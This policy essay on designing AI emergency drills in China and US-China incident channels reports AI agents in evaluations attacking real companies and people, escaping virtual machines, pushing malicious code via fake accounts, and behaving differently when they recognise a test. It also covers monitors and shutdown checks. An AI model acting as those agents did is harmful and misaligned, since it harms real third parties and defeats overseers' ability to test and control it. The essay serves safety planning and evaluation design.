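The agents in AISI's test began acting out of bounds on 25 July, but staff did not find out until the morning of 28 July, when AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving a test machine. The alert came from there because nobody had set up a monitor to watch the agents as they worked. Within an hour, staff had ended every run and isolated the machines. A drill's referee would do well to match that response time, but it is of limited use if the referee takes three days to learn that the drill needs to be stopped.

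AISI found no resulting real-world harm, but wrote that the margin in several cases was narrow and depended on alert people. The test's design was part of the cause. Some agents had instructions that wrongly implied there was no solution within the rules, and nobody had told them not to deceive outsiders. But agents in other runs went out of bounds even though they had everything they needed.

Chinese organisers have no reason to assume that domestic models are safer. The Indian Express article *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* lists the Chinese developer Moonshot AI among the companies that recently disclosed unwanted behaviour by their agents.

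### Better walls

AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident. It resumed most of its work around the end of September, after tightening internet access, introducing live monitoring and reviewing how it designs tests, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Anthropic has asked outside testers who use its unreleased models with weakened safeguards to accept a set of conditions, which resemble the student exercise's rules with machines to enforce them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists the main ones:

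- The test runs in a closed environment with no internet access by default, and testers check this before every evaluation.
- Testers confirm that the task has a solution.
- The instructions name the targets, the permitted actions and the limits of the network.
- A monitor follows the agent's reasoning, actions and network traffic, and ends the run if the agent leaves its scope.

Anthropic also wants testers to phrase limits as orders. "You should not access the internet" is better than "You do not have internet access", because the order still applies if somebody has misconfigured the network, while the second statement becomes false. An agent that believes it is offline will conclude that any website it reaches is part of the test.

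An AI can also escape from a replica. When OpenAI moved its training of advanced models offline, it had agents attack the new defenses, and they found flaws that let them escape their virtual machines. Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* reports that OpenAI has since fixed these flaws. Anthropic advises having the model try to escape before the real test starts, under close supervision, without internet access and ideally inside a second closed environment. Drill organisers could do the same in the week before a drill, when an escape would only delay the drill.

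### When people mistake a drill for an emergency

A drill can cause harm without any hacking. On 9 November 1979, a recording of a simulated missile attack from an exercise scenario was mistakenly sent outside the headquarters of the North American Aerospace Defense Command. American fighter aircraft, none carrying nuclear weapons, took off in response. Built-in checks exposed the error in less than six minutes, according to Eurasia Review's *A Simulated War Must Never Become A Real Military Order*, and the aircraft returned.

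An AI drill would produce many messages that could cause a similar alarm, such as a report that copies of an escaped agent are running on an ambulance service's computers. A duty officer outside the drill who received it might switch off a working service. AI tools that summarise messages add to the risk. One assistant may drop the word "exercise" from a report, a second may put the summary into a briefing, and a third may quote the briefing. An official would then have three documents that seem to confirm one another but describe the same invented event.

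Organisers can reduce this danger by labelling every message as a drill in both its heading and its text, and by sending injects through a separate channel. Anyone who receives an order with real effects should have to confirm it with a named person outside the drill. Eurasia Review suggests testing these barriers, for example by removing the label from one message and recording who notices. Organisers also need a phrase that means "this is real", because criminals may attack a bank during a drill and its staff may mistake the intrusion for an inject.

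Foreign governments may misread a drill as well. During NATO's Able Archer exercise in 1983, Soviet forces took unusual readiness measures. A later American intelligence review concluded that some Soviet leaders may have feared a real attack, but it did not settle how deep that fear went. If agents in a Chinese drill sent attack traffic through rented machines abroad, the authorities there would have no way to know it was practice. The traffic should stay on a replica that also simulates the foreign countries' networks.

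### Models that recognise a test

The agents in the Irregular tests made the opposite mistake from the air-defense staff of 1979, because they took real companies for simulated ones. Anthropic's three models then behaved differently. Opus 4.7, the oldest, eventually recognised in all four of its runs that the target was real, and carried on. Mythos 5 considered early on that its plan would be wrong if the internet was real. It then decided that it was still in a simulation, partly because the computers showed a date in 2026, which it took as a sign of staging. An unreleased newer model stopped after it had broken into one company and realised that the company had nothing to do with the test. Google says that Gemini also stopped in all three of its cases, according to Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?*

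These differences might mean that newer models are safer, or that they recognized the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether newer models did better in AISI's case because of better training or because they knew they were being evaluated.

If a model recognizes a drill, its behavior can distort the results in either direction. A model that detects signs of observation may behave better than it would in ordinary use, so a clean result can be too reassuring. A model that treats its targets as imaginary may do things it would otherwise refuse, which makes its behavior look worse than it would be in real use and makes an accidental connection to the internet more dangerous.

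To find out how much the belief mattered, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues at AISI rebuilt the original test as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned, for invalid reasons, that the people it was attacking were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. According to The Indian Express, the researchers repeatedly edited the model's summary of its own work to state that the target was a real person unconnected to the test, and the attack rate did not fall.

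A mistaken belief therefore explains only part of the behaviour. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in other companies' models, and they advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model wrote that everything was simulated. The same advice would suit a drill's referee, who will be tempted to excuse an agent that believed it was in a simulation.

Models still differ a good deal. Anthropic restarted several models from the same point in the record of AISI's incident. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of these replays, while three other models did so in 0–13%. Organisers should therefore test the exact model they intend to use, since good results with a related one may not carry over.

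Hiding the test from the agent is difficult. In April 2026 AISI reported that it had put OpenClaw, the open-source agent that Chinese regulators restricted that year, in a closed environment and tried to hide from the agent where it was running. The agent identified AISI by name, inferred who one of its human operators was and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

The more convincing a replica is, the harder it is for an agent to tell it apart from the outside world, and the more harm the agent may do if it gets out. An obviously fake replica avoids that confusion but encourages the agent to behave as if it were being tested. Organisers can measure part of this effect by telling the agent that it is in an exercise in half the runs and not telling it in the other half. If it breaks its limits in two of 50 runs when told and nine of 50 when not told, the second figure is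 safer to plan with, though it may still be too low because the agent will have guessed in some of those runs.

The barriers have to work whatever the agent believes. AISI (2026) writes that test environments must "prevent models from causing harm regardless of whether they behave as expected".

### What belongs where

A drill can combine live systems, replicas and tabletop exercises, and each part should use the most realistic option that is safe.

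| Part of the drill | Where it belongs now | What would justify moving it |
|---|---|---|
| Human attackers break in, and defenders find and remove them | Live systems on an agreed list | To a replica, if attackers interrupt a service or touch an unlisted system |
| AI companies, banks, police and regulators warn one another | Real telephones and duty staff, with marked messages | To a table, if a message leaks out and somebody outside acts on it |
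| AI agents attack many organisations at once | Replica | To live systems in steps, as described below |
| An AI agent leaves its limits and copies itself | Replica, with a simple scripted program in its place | No case for live systems at present |
| A hospital or control room works without its AI service | Replica with dummy cases, then a short planned stop on the live service | To the live service, once staff have restored the replica on time and extra staff are on duty |
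| Ministers cut off a province's network or its electricity | Table | No live version; technicians can practise the steps on a replica |

The third row is the hardest to settle, because AI attackers are the reason for holding a new kind of drill. As a cautious first step, agents could search a replica for a way in, and human testers could then try the same route on the live network if it is on the agreed list. This would show whether the bank's staff notice an intruder using that route, but not whether they can keep up with an agent. To test that, the referee could also feed harmless copies of the replica's alerts into the bank's monitoring tools at their original speed. Staff would then face a machine-speed attack without any agent on their network.

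The next step would be to let agents act on live systems, with a person approving each action. The approvals make the drill safer but slow it down. If an agent proposes 600 actions and the approver needs 30 seconds for each, the approvals alone take five hours, which is longer than some real attackers needed in 2026 to take over a company's cloud systems. Approvers also get tired and stop reading the requests. This method would therefore be worth using only for short sequences that the replica cannot reproduce, such as an old link between a bank and a supplier.

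Agents should not act on live systems without approval until there is strong evidence that they stay within their limits. Clean runs on a replica provide only limited evidence. If an agent makes no attempt to leave its scope in *n* independent runs, its true rate of attempts could still be as high as about 3/*n* (at 95% confidence). After 300 clean runs, the rate could still be 1%. Organisers would need about 30,000 clean runs to be reasonably sure that it was below one in 10,000, and even then only for that model in that setting. A run with a failed attempt is not clean, because a barrier that stopped one attempt may not stop the next. And if the agent behaved well because it recognised the replica, these runs are weak evidence of how it would behave on live systems.

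The organisers would also have to show that they can stop the agents. According to Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI*, an order to stop must reach every process to which an agent has delegated work, and records that the agent cannot alter must confirm that it did. A referee could test this by halting an agent on the replica halfway through an attack and looking for anything still running. The bank under attack would have to agree to the drill, as would the owners of systems it shares with others, such as a cloud provider. The bank would also need to have restored its backups recently.

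Permission to use live systems should expire when anything important changes. AISI had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as models improved. Agents should return to the replica whenever the model, tools or network settings change. They should also return after any action outside the agreed scope, and stay there until the organisers know the cause. SC Media's commentary suggests recording each test's configuration, so that if someone discovers a fault three months later, the organisers can tell which runs it affected.

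Organisers should write these conditions down before the first drill. OpenAI has said that it will train advanced models without internet access until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but according to Engadget it has not explained what those improvements would be. An agency that left its conditions similarly undefined would have to decide case by case, probably under pressure from leaders who want each drill to look more impressive than the last.

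## Who would run AI drills, and who would have to take part?

No Chinese agency has everything an AI drill needs. The police know how to run live attacks, and the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, decides which AI services may open to the public. The industry ministry oversees the telecom and cloud companies that could cut off an escaped agent. The scientists who best understand advanced models cannot give orders to anyone. It would probably work best for the CAC to lead and the others to supply what it lacks. No AI rule requires developers to hold drills, but the police could probably make them attend.

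### Choosing a lead agency

| Body | What it would bring | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|
| MPS | About a decade of live-fire exercises, and the power to summon managers and impose penalties | Regular dealings with developers about how their models behave |
| CAC | Control over the registration of AI services, and the job of coordinating responses to network and data incidents | A known record of running attacks on working systems |
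| MIIT | Influence over telecom and cloud operators | Distance from the industry, which it also has to promote |
| China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) | Member institutes that test advanced models | Any power of command |

The MPS could start soonest, since it already has attackers, rules and referees. But its exercise is built around break-ins, while the hardest parts of an AI drill are warning other companies and proving that a shutdown worked. Developers would also have to show their internal records to the police, who might later use them in an investigation.

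The CAC already has power over AI developers. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, a study of who controls AI policy in Beijing and Washington, describes the CAC's registration system as the main clearance that a generative AI service needs. The CAC's warnings are also likely to reach the top leadership quickly, because Xi Jinping's chief of staff, Cai Qi, holds a position on the Party commission above it. The drawback is that the CAC is also a censor, and its head, Zhuang Rongwen, is a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department. Developers might fear that it would treat harmful answers recorded in a drill as content violations, and in a real emergency it might be slow to warn the public.

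CnAISDA, unveiled in February 2025, is a network of institutes such as the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua University's AI governance institute. Several members test models, though the association itself does not. Staff from those members could write drill scenarios and judge whether a developer's claims are technically believable.

The Ministry of State Security may also want a role. Its minister, Chen Yixin, called in 2026 for a platform to supervise AI safety and for regular guidance on preventing risks, according to the Hong Kong financial news service ET Net (*國家安全部部長撰文談AI發展六大風險挑戰*, 2026). He did not say which agency should run the platform.

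Asia Society concludes that Beijing "still lacks a clearly empowered frontier-AI risk evaluator". It calls the underlying problem an expertise-authority gap, meaning that no one has both the expertise to test a model and the authority to give orders about it. In *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA*, an October 2026 essay, Lee and Hedlin likewise find that China has no central AI safety body with a specific mandate. A longer version of the essay, Delo's *Kako bosta velesili krotili umetno inteligenco*, adds that many of the best experts work at private institutes that cannot demand access to a company's newest models or inspect its logs.

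This gap would hamper referees, who cannot check a developer's claims without seeing its logs. The order that sets up a drill should therefore give referees access to the relevant logs until the drill ends. The State Council would be the natural body to issue the order because several ministries have to obey it.

The CAC should not supply the referees, even if it leads the drill, because it would be judging its own performance. An AI drill also tests the agencies, including how long the CAC takes to suspend a service and whether the police call the right company. A panel from the technical institutes, with a few experienced MPS referees for the hacking, would be more credible, though most of those institutes depend on the state for money or approval.

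### Can the authorities compel AI developers?

Operators of critical information infrastructure have the strongest duty to hold drills, and AI developers do not clearly belong to that category. The sectors the MPS named in 2020 include telecommunications, energy and finance, but not AI. Officials could still designate an AI developer, for example if hospitals across a province depended on its model. The list of designated operators is not public, so outsiders cannot tell whether officials have designated any.

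The operators that buy AI services are easier to reach. A power company already has to rehearse its emergency plan, and its contract could require its AI supplier to take part. Such contracts would cover the developers whose customers matter most, but not a laboratory testing a model that nobody has bought yet, which was roughly OpenAI's situation in July 2026.

The police have a more direct way to bring in developers. The Ministry of Public Security's 2020 instructions tell network operators to cooperate with the exercises that the police organise every year, and a company that runs an online AI service is a network operator under Chinese law. The ministry could probably use these instructions to call in a developer now. The company might object that the ministry wrote them with network break-ins in mind, not drills on how the company's own model behaves.

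AI-specific rules add little. The registration rules for public AI services do not require drills. The amended Cybersecurity Law's clause on AI sets no detailed obligations for companies, according to The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance*. TC260's emergency guide recommends drills, but companies don't have to follow it.

A general AI law could change this. In May 2026, the State Council's annual legislative plan called for faster work on comprehensive AI legislation, according to Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置* (2026). The national legislature only listed the subject among projects it would review if they were ready. The Legal 500 reports that no official draft has appeared.

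Scholars have also drafted several versions of a Chinese AI law. *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences and translated by Concordia AI for DigiChina, proposes a dedicated AI regulator and licences for high-risk activities. Another group's draft singles out "critical AI" for special attention, according to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Scholars' Draft)* (2024). In October 2026, AI Safety in China reported on further expert drafts. These are all proposals, so none of them legally obliges developers to hold drills.

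Licensing would make it simple to compel companies to take part, because the regulator could require a yearly drill as a condition of keeping a licence. This would also fit China's 2026 five-year plan, which calls for a system to manage AI risks over a model's whole life, including emergency response, according to The Star's *China’s five-year plan emphasises ‘orderly’ AI development amid global tech volatility* (2026).

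### Penalties, volunteers and secrecy

Purely voluntary drills would probably attract the companies that need them least. Only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any release in the previous year, according to Concordia AI figures quoted in a Jewish World Review column. If only those five volunteered, organisers would learn nothing about the others.

Compulsory drills ensure that everyone takes part, but a company that expects punishment for a bad result will hide it. Suppose an engineer discovers during a drill that the shutdown command does not reach one data centre. The fine for admitting this is 500,000 yuan, and the fine for concealing it is 2 million yuan, but the referee has only a 20% chance of finding out. Concealing the fault would then cost the company 400,000 yuan on average, which is less than the fine for admitting it. The regulator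 could triple the fine for concealment, but it would do better to drop the fine for admitting the fault, because then even a small chance of discovery would make concealment the more expensive choice.

Drills should be compulsory for the largest AI developers. Companies should be penalized for refusing to attend, falsifying records or failing to make repairs, but generally not for weaknesses that the drill uncovers. A full amnesty would go too far, because a negligent company could use the drill to escape penalties for faults it had known about for years. Protection could be limited to faults that the company first discovered in the drill and repaired by an agreed date.

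Draft opinions that China's National Data Administration released for comment in November 2026 tell AI companies to set up emergency handling mechanisms. A company could reduce or escape liability by showing that it had followed the law and taken reasonable measures, according to ET Net's *國家數據局擬完善數據規則* (2026). The draft concerns harmful or infringing output, and ET Net's summary does not mention drills. But if courts accepted a record of drills and repairs as proof of reasonable measures, companies would have a financial reason to take part.

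Officials would have good reasons to keep the results secret. A full report on a drill would list weaknesses, and participants speak more freely when they do not expect their mistakes to be made public. The United States also keeps some of this work secret. Under an executive order of June 2026, its agencies are developing a test of advanced models' hacking ability that is classified partly because published thresholds could reveal sensitive cyber capabilities, according to Asia Society.

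Secrecy also means that other developers repeat mistakes they never hear about, and that the public cannot tell whether officials are prepared. Kendra Schaefer, who follows technology policy at the consultancy Trivium China, sees China's handling of Covid-19 as a precedent. Trivium China's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* summarises her view that after a major AI incident Beijing would probably not share what had happened. If she is right, reporting on drills would be useful practice for a government that finds disclosure difficult.

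The case for secrecy is much stronger for logs, unrepaired flaws and company names, which could help an attacker, than for the time a ministry took to answer the telephone, which would help little. Yet response times are also the results officials would most like to hide. Organisers could send technical lessons to every developer once repairs are complete, and publish the agencies' response times each year.

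### Limits on emergency powers

An AI drill would also give officials practice in using exceptional powers, such as closing a company's service or cutting off part of a network, and they may then use those powers more readily. The Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, argues that fear of AI catastrophe could make emergency powers seem normal before any emergency occurs, and that lawmakers should limit them in advance. Many American states wrote their emergency laws for floods, fires and enemy attacks, but a governor could try to use them after an AI incident. Some of these laws allow a governor to suspend regulations, restrict movement and take over private property.

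Cato wants an emergency declaration to depend on objective findings, for example from a technical body independent of the company involved. The declaration would lapse after a short period, such as 14 days, unless the legislature approved it, and each extension would need a new vote and new evidence. The law would also list the powers available in an AI incident and exclude the most sweeping ones. Cato draws its evidence from the pandemic. Pennsylvania's voters capped emergency declarations at 21 days in 2021, but the governor had already used his powers and the issue had become partisan.

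The AI Kill Switch Act, which two members of the US Congress introduced in July 2026, shows what fixed triggers might look like. According to *2026全球AI立法大变局* (Liu and Li, 2026), a commentary by two Chinese lawyers, the bill would let the homeland security secretary order a company to restrict or shut down an AI system after at least 10 deaths, more than $100 million in direct economic damage, or an attempt by the system to hide from or evade shutdown. The evasion trigger is the most useful for loss of control, because officials could act before anyone was hurt. It would have covered the escaping agent that TC260's grades would probably rank as a minor incident.

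Chinese officials already have broad emergency powers. If the State Council were also given the explicit authority over AI systems that Zhou Hui has proposed, the law granting it would be the obvious place to set limits. Cato's main safeguard would not transfer easily, because China's legislature does not independently check the leadership. Automatic expiry, written reasons and higher-level approval for each extension would suit the Chinese system better. An independent technical finding would also be hard to obtain until Beijing has an evaluator with the authority to make one.

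A drawback of strict triggers is that the next emergency may not match any of them, and China's national overall plan deliberately lets officials act early against unlikely but extreme events. Cato replies that a governor could still act in the first hours, because its limits would apply to how long the powers last and what else he can do with them.

Drills can test the end of an emergency as well as its beginning. On the third day, the referee could announce that specialists have found and stopped the last copy of the agent, then time how long officials take to restore the network and return any equipment they took. If nobody knows who can sign the order to end the emergency, the plan needs a clause that names that person.

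### Drills between China and the United States

An AI agent that escapes in one country can attack another, whose government may think the attack was deliberate. In September 2026, during Xi's visit to Washington, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on AI and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts. The White House said the next exchange would take place "by" November, and China's State Council said "in" November.

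Whether it took place depends on what counts as an exchange. Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication on AI safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). But neither side put this in a written statement, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

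The AI dialogue has the leaders' support, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of officials and experts by late November, and there is little public sign of a working routine. By contrast, the two governments' new Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

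The incident channel is also unfinished. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, asked whether the text defines an "incident" and who would be at each end of the channel. Existing links between the two governments are a poor model. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that the defense telephone link needs 48 hours' notice before a call. That is half the time OpenAI took, after Hugging Face's announcement, to link its agents to the break-in. Calls on the leaders' hotline went unanswered after the bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after the collision of two military aircraft near Hainan in 2001.

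A first joint tabletop could therefore be about the call itself. In an invented scenario, hospitals in one Chinese and one American city report the same unusual intrusion, coming from rented machines in a third country. Each team receives only its own side's injects and has to decide whether this is an incident, who should call, how the other side can confirm the caller's identity and what to tell the press. Each message would cover the same five points:

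- when the incident began, and whether it is continuing
- what kind of service it affects
- whether the sender thinks the source is on its own territory
- how certain the sender is
- what the sender wants the other side to do

After each call, both teams would write down what they thought the other had told them, and the referees would compare the two versions. A mismatch in a drill does no harm, but in a real crisis one side might hear "we cannot rule out that it came from here" as a confession.

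The players could also agree on warning signs. In April 2026 an American group presented audiences in Shanghai and Beijing with a method for detecting early signs of loss of control, adapted from the way intelligence agencies watch for signs of attack (Kelly, Beall and Elmgren 2026, *Ahead of Beijing*). Two governments could agree that an agent copying itself to outside servers is a warning sign without revealing how either would detect it.

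Both sides would have reason to be suspicious, given the Chinese exercises' links to state hacking and the offensive mission of America's National Security Agency. A communications drill would remove much of this concern because neither side would attack anything or share vulnerabilities, network plans or model parameters. It would still reveal something about how each government makes decisions and what it is prepared to admit. Using invented response times and stand-ins for the real duty officers would reveal less but make the drill less realistic. A joint live-fire exercise would be much harder to justify, since each side would see how the other's attackers work.

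Earlier US-China talks failed partly because the two sides sent different kinds of people. At Geneva in 2024, the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese sent foreign policy specialists who hoped to loosen export controls on chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) recommends delegations that pair senior officials with technical experts, and an agenda that leaves out export controls. *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue* (Godek and Elmgren) cites the two countries' talks on military safety at sea as evidence that such contacts can last if the meetings are regular, the subject is narrow and both sides benefit.

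Sceptics doubt that Beijing wants any of this. Before a summit, McGuire predicted in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* that China would not negotiate in good faith on AI safety, and favoured a narrow dialogue combined with strong pressure over chips. That objection may not rule out a communications drill, because neither side would have to trust the other's promises or give anything up. A drill cannot make a government answer the telephone, but monthly test calls would show whether the line worked, and after a series of missed calls the other side would know not to rely on it.

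The officials on the line also need AI companies to tell them about safety incidents. No American federal law specifically requires companies to do so, and Chinese companies do not supply the necessary information either, according to Lee and Hedlin. A joint drill should therefore begin inside each country, with an engineer who has noticed something odd and a company that has to decide whether to tell its government.
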